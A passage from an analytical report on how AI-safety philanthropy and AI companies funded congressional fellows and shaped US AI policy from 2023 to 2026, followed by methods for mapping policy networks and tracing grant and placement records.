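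Four days later, in the Fortune AI newsletter issue *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy "is covertly wielding influence across Washington". Lazzaro also described the fellows as "directly influencing AI policy" and the whole operation as the work of "Silicon Valley forces". Bordelon had shown that the fellows were in a position to influence policy and had reported critics' fears that they would. Lazzaro presented that influence as fact and added the claim that it was covert.

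### Present harms and licensing

Raji and Venkatasubramanian had warned that talk of extinction would use up Congress's limited attention. Politico covered their complaint at length in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* at the end of 2023, describing effective altruists as "dominating" Washington's approach to AI. One biosecurity researcher called their arrival "an epic infiltration". Another said that lawmakers were starting to take existential risk for granted simply because they heard about it so often. Representative Ted Lieu, who was unsure whether AI posed such threats, wondered why the tech-funded groups did not also press for laws against present harms, such as bias in facial recognition.

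Only one person in the article described money changing what researchers worked on. Nancy Connell of Rutgers University had recently worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy had funded heavily. Connell said that superiors there pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic to win more grants. The center answered that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" Open Philanthropy's first grant, in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had never funded it to work on existential risks. Several other critics spoke anonymously because they or their employers depended on the same donors. Their anonymity suggests how much influence the donors had in a small field, but it also makes the critics' claims hard to check.

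Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, called it a mistake to read the focus on catastrophe as "a dismissal of all other research". He said people had also derided the group's pandemic work as speculative before Covid. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesperson, said that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside others. Neither man really answered the objection, because a research field can study two problems at once more easily than Congress can legislate on both.

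What the government did next is a better test of whether present harms lost out. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed a long executive order on AI that covered discrimination, fraud and the effects of AI on workers, as well as reporting rules for the most powerful models. RAND's senior staff had helped to write the order, so neglect of present harms was more likely to show there than in any other document. In Congress, Senator Cory Booker, Representative Valerie Foushee and others went on arguing that present harms mattered more. Senator Rounds, who had a Horizon fellow, told reporters in December that the thought of AI-designed biological weapons kept him up at night. He shared the funders' fear, however he came to it, but did not adopt most of their remedy, and he said that he would not put significant brakes on American companies while Chinese ones raced ahead.

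The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told Politico that the money for AI policy staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided", which was probably true of the kinds of staff he had in mind. He had also heard that the newcomers were having trouble persuading people because they seemed arrogant and asked for huge changes. If both remarks are right, the safety groups could outspend the researchers who study present harms. Showing that they displaced those researchers would require a count of hearings or bills before and after the newcomers arrived, which the critics did not offer.

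There is clear evidence that people in the network advocated licensing, but only weak evidence that they did so to benefit AI companies. Alstott proposed it in an email, and Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Critics said the policy would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which makes it less likely that the network was working for Anthropic. OpenAI did favor licensing, but Moskovitz had no known stake in OpenAI. Hanson offered a simpler explanation, that many effective altruists think a few closely watched companies are safer than many unwatched ones. People who believe that would favor licensing without being paid to, even though it suits the incumbents. Raji's prediction that licensing would entrench those incumbents could still be right, but it was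 never tested because no licensing law passed.

### The companies' own fellows

Bordelon's second report, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (December 3, 2023), described an arrangement in which AI companies did help pay for congressional staff. It covered six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate that October. They worked for Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and the Banking Committee. Five had doctorates, and two had held jobs at big technology companies. According to AAAS, about 35 percent of the money came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, and the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals.

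The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July, Mundie told the head of AAAS, Sudip Parikh, that the next regular class of fellows would not start until September 2024, too late for what he called a "once in a hundred years phenomenon". Mundie then wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, asking for money, and contributed a small amount himself. AAAS started the program within about two months. Google and OpenAI had never given to AAAS before, and none of the five companies paid for its much larger regular program that year.

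Mundie said the plan was a personal initiative that nobody at the companies had suggested or reviewed. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI all said they had no part in selecting, training or placing the fellows, and Julia MacKenzie, AAAS's chief program officer, said AAAS had not allowed them one. Stretton was unpersuaded and compared the program to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. One of the six fellows did work for that committee, although the sponsors sold software and chips.

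Stretton's objection is much stronger against this program than against Horizon. The five companies sell AI products or the equipment to build them, so their interest in an AI bill is clear without tracing a philanthropist's investments. Mundie, who advised two of them, conceived the fellowship and raised money for it. The denials address who chose the fellows, but not who chose the subject and timing, which Mundie did much to decide. The case is weaker in one respect, because the Senate's narrower rule depends on the primary source of a fellow's pay, and 35 percent is not most of the money. A sponsor can therefore help pay fellows and stay outside that rule if there are enough other donors.

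Horizon was another donor. Zwetsloot said it gave $150,000 in "leftover general funds" to help AAAS start the program because Congress urgently needed AI experts. This gift is the only documented case of the two sets of money supporting the same program. Critics could see it as the safety funder and the companies building one operation together. But IBM and Nvidia soon joined the campaign against the rules that safety groups wanted, so by 2024 the sponsors of a single cohort included both sides of the main fight over AI regulation. Heinrich and Rounds each had a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow, so if money determined what fellows advised, both offices would have received contradictory advice.

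Bordelon also found companies sponsoring fellows more openly. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had placed two technology fellows with House Democrats, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, thought this was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, denied having any say in choosing those fellows or their offices. TechCongress had taken its first money from Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, but its director, Travis Moore, said it no longer accepted corporate money. It also avoided applicants who wanted to work only on AI. Moore had started the program after he had to ask a big technology company to explain a bill because nobody in Congress could.

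Nearly everyone Bordelon interviewed about remedies, including critics, pointed to the lack of money for permanent staff. An aide to Wyden called the fellowships an "essential pathway" for recruiting experts and said that better-funded offices would need fewer fellowships. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, added that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them. Short stays could ease the fear of capture, because fellows have less time to serve a sponsor, but an office that keeps replacing its experts stays dependent on whoever supplies them.

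### Letters from Congress

The first official reaction was about research funding and had little to do with fellows. On December 14, 2023, six Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the government's new AI Safety Institute. NIST had told committee staff on November 2 that it planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups, apparently without a competition. It then did not mention the plan at a public session or a later briefing. The members complained about the secrecy and about groups' research that had not been peer reviewed. They named no recipient, but Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified RAND as one, citing two people who knew of the plan, and the letter's examples of unreviewed work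 included a RAND report. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

Two months earlier, Bordelon had listed the House Science Committee among the hosts of Horizon fellows. The committee's leaders nevertheless wrote a letter criticizing a planned grant to one of Open Philanthropy's main grantees and questioning the quality of the field's research. One letter is not enough to measure anyone's influence, but it is some evidence against the idea that fellows capture the offices that host them.

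On July 1, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four executive branch agencies: the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Commerce, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation. Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the news, reported that he had given them until July 15 to respond. In the letter to the trade commission, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz asked for the name of everyone working there on an IPA assignment or through a similar program, with their title, office, duties and written agreement. He also asked how many employees the agency had hired for AI work since October 2023, and how much of their time they spent on it.

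These questions were sensible because the Government Accountability Office had reported in 2022 that the Office of Personnel Management lacked complete data and did not know how often agencies used such assignments. Full answers from four agencies would have given the public a partial roster, which was more than the government had.

Cruz's argument around the questions was much looser. Biden's order had told agencies to take more than a hundred actions, and the White House announced in April 2024 that they had met every 180-day deadline after hiring only 150 people for AI work. Cruz asked who had done the rest of the work, and suggested that outside organizations "may" have supplied the staff. But his own letter lists other ways the agencies could have managed, such as pausing projects or giving existing employees more to do. He relied on a New York Post story from March 2024 for the claim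 that Moskovitz was paying officials' salaries, and on Politico's October report for his general suspicion of AI fellows. He concluded from these that "large AI technology companies are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside".

Cruz's letter does not describe any company paying an official's salary, though it names two officials who had previously worked for AI companies. Paul Christiano of the AI Safety Institute had worked at OpenAI, and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council had worked at Google DeepMind. The committee's press release was nonetheless headlined *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* and referred to "Big Tech AI employees". Cruz did not ask about the AAAS program in the Senate, which was then the best-documented case of AI companies helping to pay for government staff. Both Republicans and Democrats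 had hosted its fellows.

Neither the four agencies nor Cruz appear to have published any replies. The trade commission had ignored an earlier inquiry from the committee's staff. Axios expected a longer investigation if Republicans won the Senate that November, which they did. In January 2025 Cruz became the committee's chairman, which gave him more power to demand answers. President Trump revoked Biden's order the same month, so Cruz probably had less reason to seek them. Cruz's office did not comment when a reporter asked about the matter in 2026.

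### Export controls and the Buchanan records

By 2025 the argument had moved from licensing to chips. The Washington Examiner reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and in August introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defense bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had any part in the bill. Horizon repeated that hosts direct their fellows' work.

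The newspaper had established that the fellow was working in Banks's office at about the time the office was handling the bill. That doesn't show whether the fellow made a difference, since many of Banks's colleagues wanted tighter chip controls without any help from Horizon. The same article contains a more direct sign of influence, though it concerns a think tank. Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that the organization's analyses had "informed new export controls" as well as a major executive action due the following week. He may have exaggerated, since he was describing his own organization's success to its staff. But he made the claim before the order came out, and Politico separately reported that RAND had contributed heavily to it.

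The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on government records about one official, Ben Buchanan, which the newspaper obtained in April 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act. Buchanan had directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Matheny, CSET's founding director, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, and while there he brought Buchanan in on an IPA assignment to help with AI policy. Buchanan went on to play a large part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

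According to the records, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's funding, but on this evidence its money did not cover Buchanan's work in the White House. The reimbursement does not fit Cruz's description of these assignments as a way to get "talent at no cost", or the usual suspicion that a donor pays and expects something back.

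A personal tie remains. Matheny hired Buchanan, a colleague from CSET, the institute Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money, and Buchanan had a post at Georgetown to go back to. One may fairly dislike how small that circle was. The newspaper's claim of a conflict of interest over Anthropic required several more links: Open Philanthropy funded CSET, Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in Anthropic, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. The last link carries little weight because the Biden administration issued its first big chip controls in October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. A company's later approval of a policy is poor evidence that an official made the policy for the company.

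Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner conceded that ties to CSET did not mean that donors dictated anyone's views, and that donors often support people who already agree with them. That is the most plausible reading of the Buchanan case, but it is still somewhat troubling, because donors can influence policy without giving orders if they can identify promising people early and fund their research until a government wants them.

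Three years of reporting do not seem to have changed any rule. Neither chamber appears to have rewritten its guidance on outside-funded fellows in response, and presidents can still use IPA assignments as Biden did. Congress has not given itself the permanent technical staff that both sides said they wanted. Moskovitz made the clearest change, and he did so voluntarily.

### The Anthropic stake

In 2023 Moskovitz had promised only to give away whatever he earned from Anthropic, but in early 2025 he and Tuna moved the shares themselves into a nonprofit. The Washington Examiner reported that the shares were worth roughly $500 million and that the move was meant to avoid the appearance of a conflict. By the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, November 19, 2026, the stake was worth billions, according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest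 I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The Times also reported that Moskovitz had been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, a tie missing from Politico's 2023 list. Levine, now speaking for the couple, said that they would not personally profit from selling the shares, but he declined to name the nonprofit.

The transfer addresses the charge of personal gain only from 2025 onward. Moskovitz still held the shares in 2023, when the Senate was discussing licenses for companies like Anthropic. An institutional interest also remains, because the nonprofit grows richer as Anthropic does. If the nonprofit funds AI policy work, those grants now depend partly on the fortunes of a company that the policy would regulate. Outsiders cannot check whether it funds such work, or who votes the shares, while its name remains secret.

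Moskovitz's holding may soon look like a small part of the problem. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic executives and one of two main channels through which new fortunes from Anthropic and OpenAI would probably reach charity. By one estimate, those fortunes could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. The technology site TNW concluded that independent scrutiny of AI companies "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stretton's 2023 objection concerned one donor with one investment. If Anthropic's early employees funded a fellowship, the same objection would apply to each of them, and giving through a donor-advised fund would make the connection harder for a host office to notice.

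People who grow wealthy from a company are not always loyal to it, however. "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing," Moskovitz told the Times as the company went public. That same day more than a hundred people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, among them Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Critics who see the safety network as an arm of the AI companies have to explain why its largest donor and some of its best-known members are publicly asking the company closest to it to slow down. They can fairly reply that the quarrel is recent. Nolan also reported that Anthropic counted safety researchers and policy experts among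 its closest allies for most of its history. That period includes 2023, when Horizon's first fellows were working in the Senate.

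## Choosing the question and deciding who belongs on the map

Whether Anthropic belongs on a map of the AI safety network depends on what the mapmaker wants to find out. Much of the network's future money may come from the company's founders and staff, so a map of funding would mislead without them. A map of what each group asks of Congress might instead show Anthropic as a company with its own interests, next to Nvidia and Meta.

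### What the map is for

Most maps of AI policy try to show who funds whom, who can reach whom, or who changes policy. A map of funding needs the amounts and dates of grants. A map of reach depends more on placements, meetings, hearings and former jobs. To show who changes policy, the mapmaker has to pick a decision, such as a bill or an export rule, and find out who took part, what they asked for and what the government did. This takes far more work, and many maps that draw conclusions about policy contain only grants and jobs.

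Ben Buchanan, who went from CSET to the White House on an IPA assignment, would appear in a different place on each map. On a map of funding, his White House job would have no tie to Open Philanthropy, because the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary. On a map of access, he would be one step from Jason Matheny, who had brought him in. On a map of the chip export controls, he would be near the center, regardless of who had paid for his earlier research.

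Marin and Wellman (2009), in *Social Network Analysis*, list four kinds of tie: similarities, social relations, interactions and flows. In AI policy, a grant is a flow and a briefing is an interaction. Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president is a social relation, and two officials' past membership in the same effective altruist club is a similarity. Researchers often assume that these ties occur together, for example that money moves between people who know each other. This is often true but needs to be checked. Marin and Wellman add that shared group membership is the only similarity that network analysts commonly treat as a tie. By that standard, two organizations' shared fear of an AI catastrophe would not count as a tie.

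### Rules for deciding who belongs

AI policy has no list of members to start from, as a study of school friendships has in the class register. In the 1980s the sociologists Edward Laumann, Peter Marsden and David Prensky called this difficulty the boundary specification problem. According to Small, Perry and colleagues (2021), in *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis*, the three sociologists argued that network data often fail to mirror the social structure people live in. The data are valid only if the boundary, meaning the rule for including people and ties, fits the system under study. Nowell, Velez and colleagues (2018), in *Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains*, warn that network measures are highly sensitive to this choice, since the findings reflect whom the researcher counted.

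A mapmaker can take the boundary from the participants, who usually have some idea of who is in their field, or impose one that suits the question. Methodologists call these the realist and nominalist approaches, and *On Network Theory* traces some of the confusion in network research to the difference between them. An imposed boundary is legitimate. "Every organization that has received a grant from Open Philanthropy" defines a clear set that anyone can check. It becomes a problem when the mapmaker then writes about the members as if they thought of themselves as a group and acted as one.

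Studies of policy usually include people by formal position, by reputation or by participation in a decision. The position rule includes everyone who holds certain jobs, such as the staff of committees that handle AI, the heads of think tanks and current fellows. Two researchers with the same list of jobs should get the same map. But the rule misses people like Craig Mundie, who got the AAAS fellowship for AI started without holding office in Congress or at AAAS. Lists of positions also go out of date. AI Watch, a public roster of people at AI safety organizations, has 801 positions that began in 2021, 397 from 2022 and only two from 2023. Another 1,237 have no start date. The roster lists Paul Christiano at nine organizations, including OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, but omits the government's AI Safety Institute, where he was working by 2024.

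Under the reputation rule, the researcher asks participants who matters and includes the names that come up most. This would probably include Mundie. Sociologists used the rule in the 1950s to find out who ran American cities, and political scientists objected that it showed only whom people believed to be powerful. The objection is fairly strong for AI policy, where the press has made certain groups famous. A congressional aide who had just read that effective altruists were "dominating" Washington might well name them. The answers also depend on whom the researcher asks, since safety researchers and chip lobbyists would give different lists.

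Under the participation rule, people belong if they took part in a particular decision, for instance by testifying, commenting on a draft or meeting the officials in charge. This rule suits the question of who changes policy better than the others do. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, by Veeraraghavan and Dinesh at Georgetown University, used a version of it to track lobbying meetings and spending on federal AI policy through public data, and found evidence of strong industry influence. Lobbying records are useful for finding companies, but they miss a fellow who drafts memos in a Senate office, since that fellow does not register as a lobbyist. The study was therefore more likely to find industry, much as a study based on a list of Open Philanthropy's grants would be more likely to find Open Philanthropy.

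Another weakness of the participation rule is that somebody must choose which decision to study. The 2023 licensing debate would bring in RAND and OpenAI, while chip export controls would bring in Nvidia and many national security hawks who have never thought about rogue AI. The rule can also miss a group that persuades a senator to drop a bill before introducing it, because there may be no decision to study. Researchers can reduce these problems by combining rules, which Marin and Wellman note is common. For example, they could start with everyone who testified or commented on a bill, ask them who else mattered, and add anyone several of them name.

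### Whose money counts

In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, published *The $43 Billion Machine*, a map that draws its boundary around donors. It covers "Effective Altruist megadonors" and the people behind Anthropic, meaning the company's co-founders, board members, investors and employees. It puts their spending so far at $5.9 billion and their commitments at another $37.8 billion. Coefficient Giving's grants make up $3.9 billion of the money spent, or about two-thirds.

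Most of those grants had nothing to do with AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists global health and animal rights among the causes, and Smith called Coefficient a major force in both fields. Matsakis's count of its AI spending to October 2023 and Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to about $850 million, a little over a fifth of the $3.9 billion. The figures do not match exactly in dates or definitions, but no reasonable adjustment would make AI the larger part. The total includes global health grants because the same donor also funds AI safety.

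The other $2 billion depends on who else is on the donor list. Bull Moose includes Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who joined Anthropic's board in 2025, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Hoffman was an early backer of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and sat on its board until 2023. Both men give heavily to Democrats for reasons that go well beyond AI, so including them counts ordinary Democratic money as effective altruist money. The list of organizations also includes the Tides Foundation and Arabella Advisors, which have handled money for a wide range of progressive causes.

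Bull Moose does not seem to apply its rule evenly. Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic, so a map that included every investor's political spending would include theirs, and would look much less like a Democratic machine. It is also unclear whose donations the report's most striking number covers. According to the summary, 99.8 percent of the network's $611 million in political giving went to Democrats. In the group's announcement, *New Report on the Pervasive Influence of Effective Altruists*, Buzzetti gives the same percentage for donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees alone. These are different sets of donors, so it would be quite a coincidence if both figures were 99.8 percent.

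The $37.8 billion makes up more than 85 percent of Bull Moose's headline total, and nobody has spent it. Much of it would come from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The people who hope to receive the money are less sure of it than Bull Moose is. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a survey from inside the effective altruism movement, describes "a lot of uncertainty" about whether and when Anthropic money will arrive, and how closely the donors will follow the movement's principles in spending it.

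Bull Moose wanted a federal law to override state AI laws, more disclosure by groups that pass money along, and scrutiny of fellowships. It offered to brief policymakers, regulators and journalists on its findings. These activities would make it a member of the AI policy network under a participation rule, along with Andreessen Horowitz and the other opponents of state regulation that its own rule leaves out.

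The $5.9 billion figure soon appeared in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), directly after a sentence about the movement's billions for shaping the debate on AI. The article explained that the sum covered six years of political causes, grantmaking and lobbying, but a hurried reader could easily assume it was all AI money. Other writers have drawn narrower boundaries. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* counted a handful of grantmakers, and Manifund's digest counted funders of AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) considered only efforts to persuade elite institutions. Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) reported communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's total for existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival.

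| Source | What the total covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bull Moose Project | Spending by donors it links to effective altruism or Anthropic, over about six years | $5.9 billion |
| Pirate Wires | Six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism, in 2025 | $1.25 billion |
| Weiss-Blatt, in Roytburg | A few donors' spending on existential risk from AI | More than $1 billion |
| Manifund | Listed funders of AI safety, in 2025 | About $566 million |
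| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously, over a decade | "Hundreds of millions" |

All five could be roughly correct, but they all need further work to show how much money has gone into changing AI policy, since even Manifund's narrower total includes a great deal of laboratory research.

### Shared fears and shared funders

Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has spent years mapping what she calls the AI existential risk ecosystem. Her map contains hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs. They share an outlook, and she describes them as promoting strict regulation of advanced AI or even a moratorium. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. She concludes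 that the ecosystem is "a top down one", not a grassroots movement.

Roytburg pointed out that entities on the map use similar language without necessarily coordinating. A common donor is better evidence of a connection, but it still doesn't show that two grantees work together. At least one grant comes closer. According to Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" within the existential risk community. Separately marking grants whose written purpose includes coordination would make the map much more informative than adding another hundred names.

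She also describes an exception to her account. Stop AI, a small group of volunteer activists who blocked the doors of OpenAI, fears extinction as much as anyone on the map but has no wealthy backer. A group can therefore share this fear without depending on the same donors. To find out how top-down the movement is, a researcher would have to search for unfunded groups as hard as for funded ones. A list compiled from donors' grant databases would miss Stop AI and make the movement look more dependent on donors than it is.

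Weiss-Blatt wants audiences to know who pays the people warning them about AI and what those people have said elsewhere, and her map is useful for that. In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, cited it for a much larger claim, that the "propaganda money" of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI. He noted that 83 percent of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

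A list of organizations and donors cannot show why the public distrusts AI, and China and the United States differ in many ways besides their AI safety groups. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. The timing is also a problem for Sacks's argument, because the Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that safety donors had spent the past decade on elite institutions and that making videos for the public was a change of strategy. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, was still complaining of a "massive awareness gap with the public".

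Mapmakers who follow money also have to decide how long past funding counts as a tie. Humans First, a group that calls for careful regulation of AI, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, and its early funding came from Open Philanthropy. In April 2026 it relaunched as a conservative organization under Amy Kremer, who helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. More than sixty Trump loyalists then signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Some of Trump's other supporters suspected that the group was a front. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that she didn't know who Moskovitz was, that the group had taken no money from him, and that it was already independent when she joined.

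Kremer belongs to the effective altruist network if any past grant counts, however distant, but not if only current grants count. Either rule is defensible for some purpose, although the first would fill the map with people who have never heard of one another. Bull Moose uses a looser standard than either. It found that the movement had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections, and it interpreted them as "cover" for a Democratic operation. Under that interpretation, no tie to a Republican could count as evidence that the network has support in both parties.

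### A map with nearly everyone on it

Mapping AI's *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* has by far the widest boundary. It aims to cover everyone "with the potential to shape AI policy" in the United States, and it uses twelve categories, one of which is safety organizations. The others include AI companies, chipmakers, congressional offices, investors, unions, journalists and groups concerned with bias and civil rights.

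The map's makers are a working group of five, including an economist, a housing expert and a political strategist who has worked in the White House. They take existential risk seriously, but they are mainly interested in who gains from AI. They write in Mapping AI's *About this project* that they want to use the map to build "a coordinated policy agenda ahead of 2028". The map is broad because people who hope to build a coalition want to see possible partners, including those who have no ties to each other yet.

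Readers of this map could easily underestimate the safety funders, because the project's examples of philanthropies are the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Bloomberg Philanthropies and Arnold Ventures, and not Coefficient Giving. The map also places twelve categories side by side without showing how much money or access each one has. The word "potential" excludes almost nobody, so membership depends in practice on who gets submitted. Anyone may propose an entry, which the team reviews by hand and expands with the help of AI. The project gives more weight to people's own accounts of their views than to outsiders' accounts, which is sensible for private individuals but riskier for a company that wants to look moderate. Contributors also state on the form what type of influence a person has, and the Mapping AI sample entry describes Dario Amodei as "Decision-maker, Builder, Narrator". These answers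 record a person's reputation for influence, since they depend on what contributors believe.

Safety researchers have also mapped their own field. *Map of AI Safety v2*, an update of a popular community guide from 2023, sorts organizations, programs and projects into sixteen categories. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, a MATS Research project from spring 2026, attempts to list every organization working on AI safety and estimate its staff and annual spending. Insiders know of small groups that a journalist would miss, but they have little reason to add Nvidia's lobbyists, because their readers want to understand the field or find a place in it. A hostile critic could republish such a list unchanged under a different title.

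### Why the starting funder ends up in the middle

Laumann and his colleagues also described a rule based on relations. The researcher starts with a few known members, called seeds, adds everyone who has a certain kind of tie to them, and repeats the step with the people just added. Journalists who trace funding work this way, often with a single funder as the seed.

Suppose a mapmaker starts with one funder and adds its 20 grantees. The funder has ties to all 20 other nodes, which is the most any node on the map can have. A grantee could equal it only by having ties to the funder and all 19 other grantees. A bakery would also have the maximum if the mapmaker started with it and added its suppliers. The funder's count is therefore a result of how the map was made, and isn't evidence that the funder is important.

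Another round of searching only partly helps. Suppose the mapmaker looks up the 20 grantees' other donors and finds a second funder that supports five of them. The second funder has 45 grantees, but the other 40 are not on the map, so it appears with five ties and the first funder with 20. If the mapmaker had started with the second funder, the same procedure would have given it 45 ties and the first funder five.

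Coefficient Giving's share of the field's money justifies placing it near the center, but a map that began with Coefficient would look much the same if that share were 7 percent. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing organizations without reference to any funder, such as all those that commented on a particular bill, and then looking up every donor to each.

Where this is impractical, a comparison network helps. The mapmaker picks a seed on another side of the debate, follows the same kinds of tie over the same period and for the same number of steps, and compares the two networks on a measure that neither seed determines in advance. Politico's reporting on the Senate fellows of autumn 2023 allows a small test. If a funder can be linked to an office through one program, Open Philanthropy reached at least five Senate offices through Horizon, while Microsoft and the four other corporate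 sponsors each reached six through AAAS. Two offices, Heinrich's and Rounds's, are on both lists.

If the count also includes money that passed through two programs, Open Philanthropy moves ahead of Microsoft. Horizon had also given money to AAAS, so Open Philanthropy gains the four AAAS offices it did not already have and reaches nine, while Microsoft stays at six. Neither count reflects how much anyone paid, and Good Ventures supplied a far larger share of Horizon's institutional money than the five companies did of the AAAS program's. Even this rough comparison shows that more than one set of donors was helping to staff the Senate, which a map of Open Philanthropy alone would not show.

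The choice of comparison can mislead too. When Coefficient Giving was asking other donors to join it, it compared AI safety with climate philanthropy, which received roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, and this made AI safety look small. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, which argues for more advocacy on AI risk, points out that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did that year. This comparison is better because it applies the same measure to both sides. But it covers only meetings in Brussels, it shows only access, and "civil society" includes many groups that do not work on catastrophic risk.

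### A checklist for reading a published map

- Put the map's question into one sentence, then see whether its ties could answer it. Grants alone cannot show who changed a bill.
- Find the rule for inclusion and try it on an awkward case, such as an unfunded group with the same views or an investor with the opposite politics.
- Find out where the search began. If the most central node was also the seed, its position tells you very little.
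- Break any total down by cause and by year, and take out pledges.
- Check how old the ties are and how many steps separate the people whom the map connects.
- Look for a comparison with the other side that follows the same rule. If there isn't one, try to sketch it from public records.
- Ask what the makers wanted readers to do, and whether they would appear on the map themselves if they applied their rule to everyone.

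## Collecting records of grants and placements

To connect Good Ventures to a Senate office through Horizon, a researcher needs evidence that Good Ventures gave Horizon a grant, that Horizon paid a fellow, and that the fellow worked in that office. No single record contains all of this. For many chains, at least one piece of evidence is missing, and readers of the finished map can't tell whether two parties have no tie or the tie just wasn't documented.

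### Grant databases and tax returns

The easiest place to start is a grantmaker's own database. Coefficient Giving's database lists the recipient, amount and date of each grant, and sometimes links to a page explaining why it was made. But a grantmaker decides what to publish. Coefficient lists 226 grants for 2025 in its two funds for AI and other catastrophic risks, and the total of any grants it left off is unknown. A funder's figures can also differ from the recipient's, as they did for CSET in 2021, so a mapmaker should record both and say which the map uses.

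Tax returns provide a check, because most sizable American nonprofits must file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service each year. Private foundations such as Good Ventures file a version called the 990-PF, which lists every grant paid. A public charity lists its grants of more than $5,000 to other organizations, along with the pay of its directors and best-paid staff. Anyone can read the returns free on the tax service's website or on ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. But a group whose year ends in December can get an extension to the following November, so a grant from January 2025 may not appear until the end of 2026.

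The public copy of a charity's tax return omits its donors' names, so a researcher has to find Horizon's donors on the donors' own returns. This misses gifts made directly by people or companies, and a donor-advised fund's return doesn't show whose money it passes on. Most fellows' names are missing too, because a charity that pays stipends reports only the number of recipients and the total paid.

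### What fellowship programs publish

Fellows' names usually come from the programs. Horizon publishes its fellows' biographies, and IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, lists its congressional fellows back to 1974. Some programs also post fellows' reports on their year, which are worth looking for because the Senate's forms have no space for the bills a fellow worked on. POGO's 2016 investigation, *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, used one of these reports to show that an IEEE-USA fellow had tried to get parts of a clean vehicle bill into a highway bill while IEEE-USA was recommending much the same policy.

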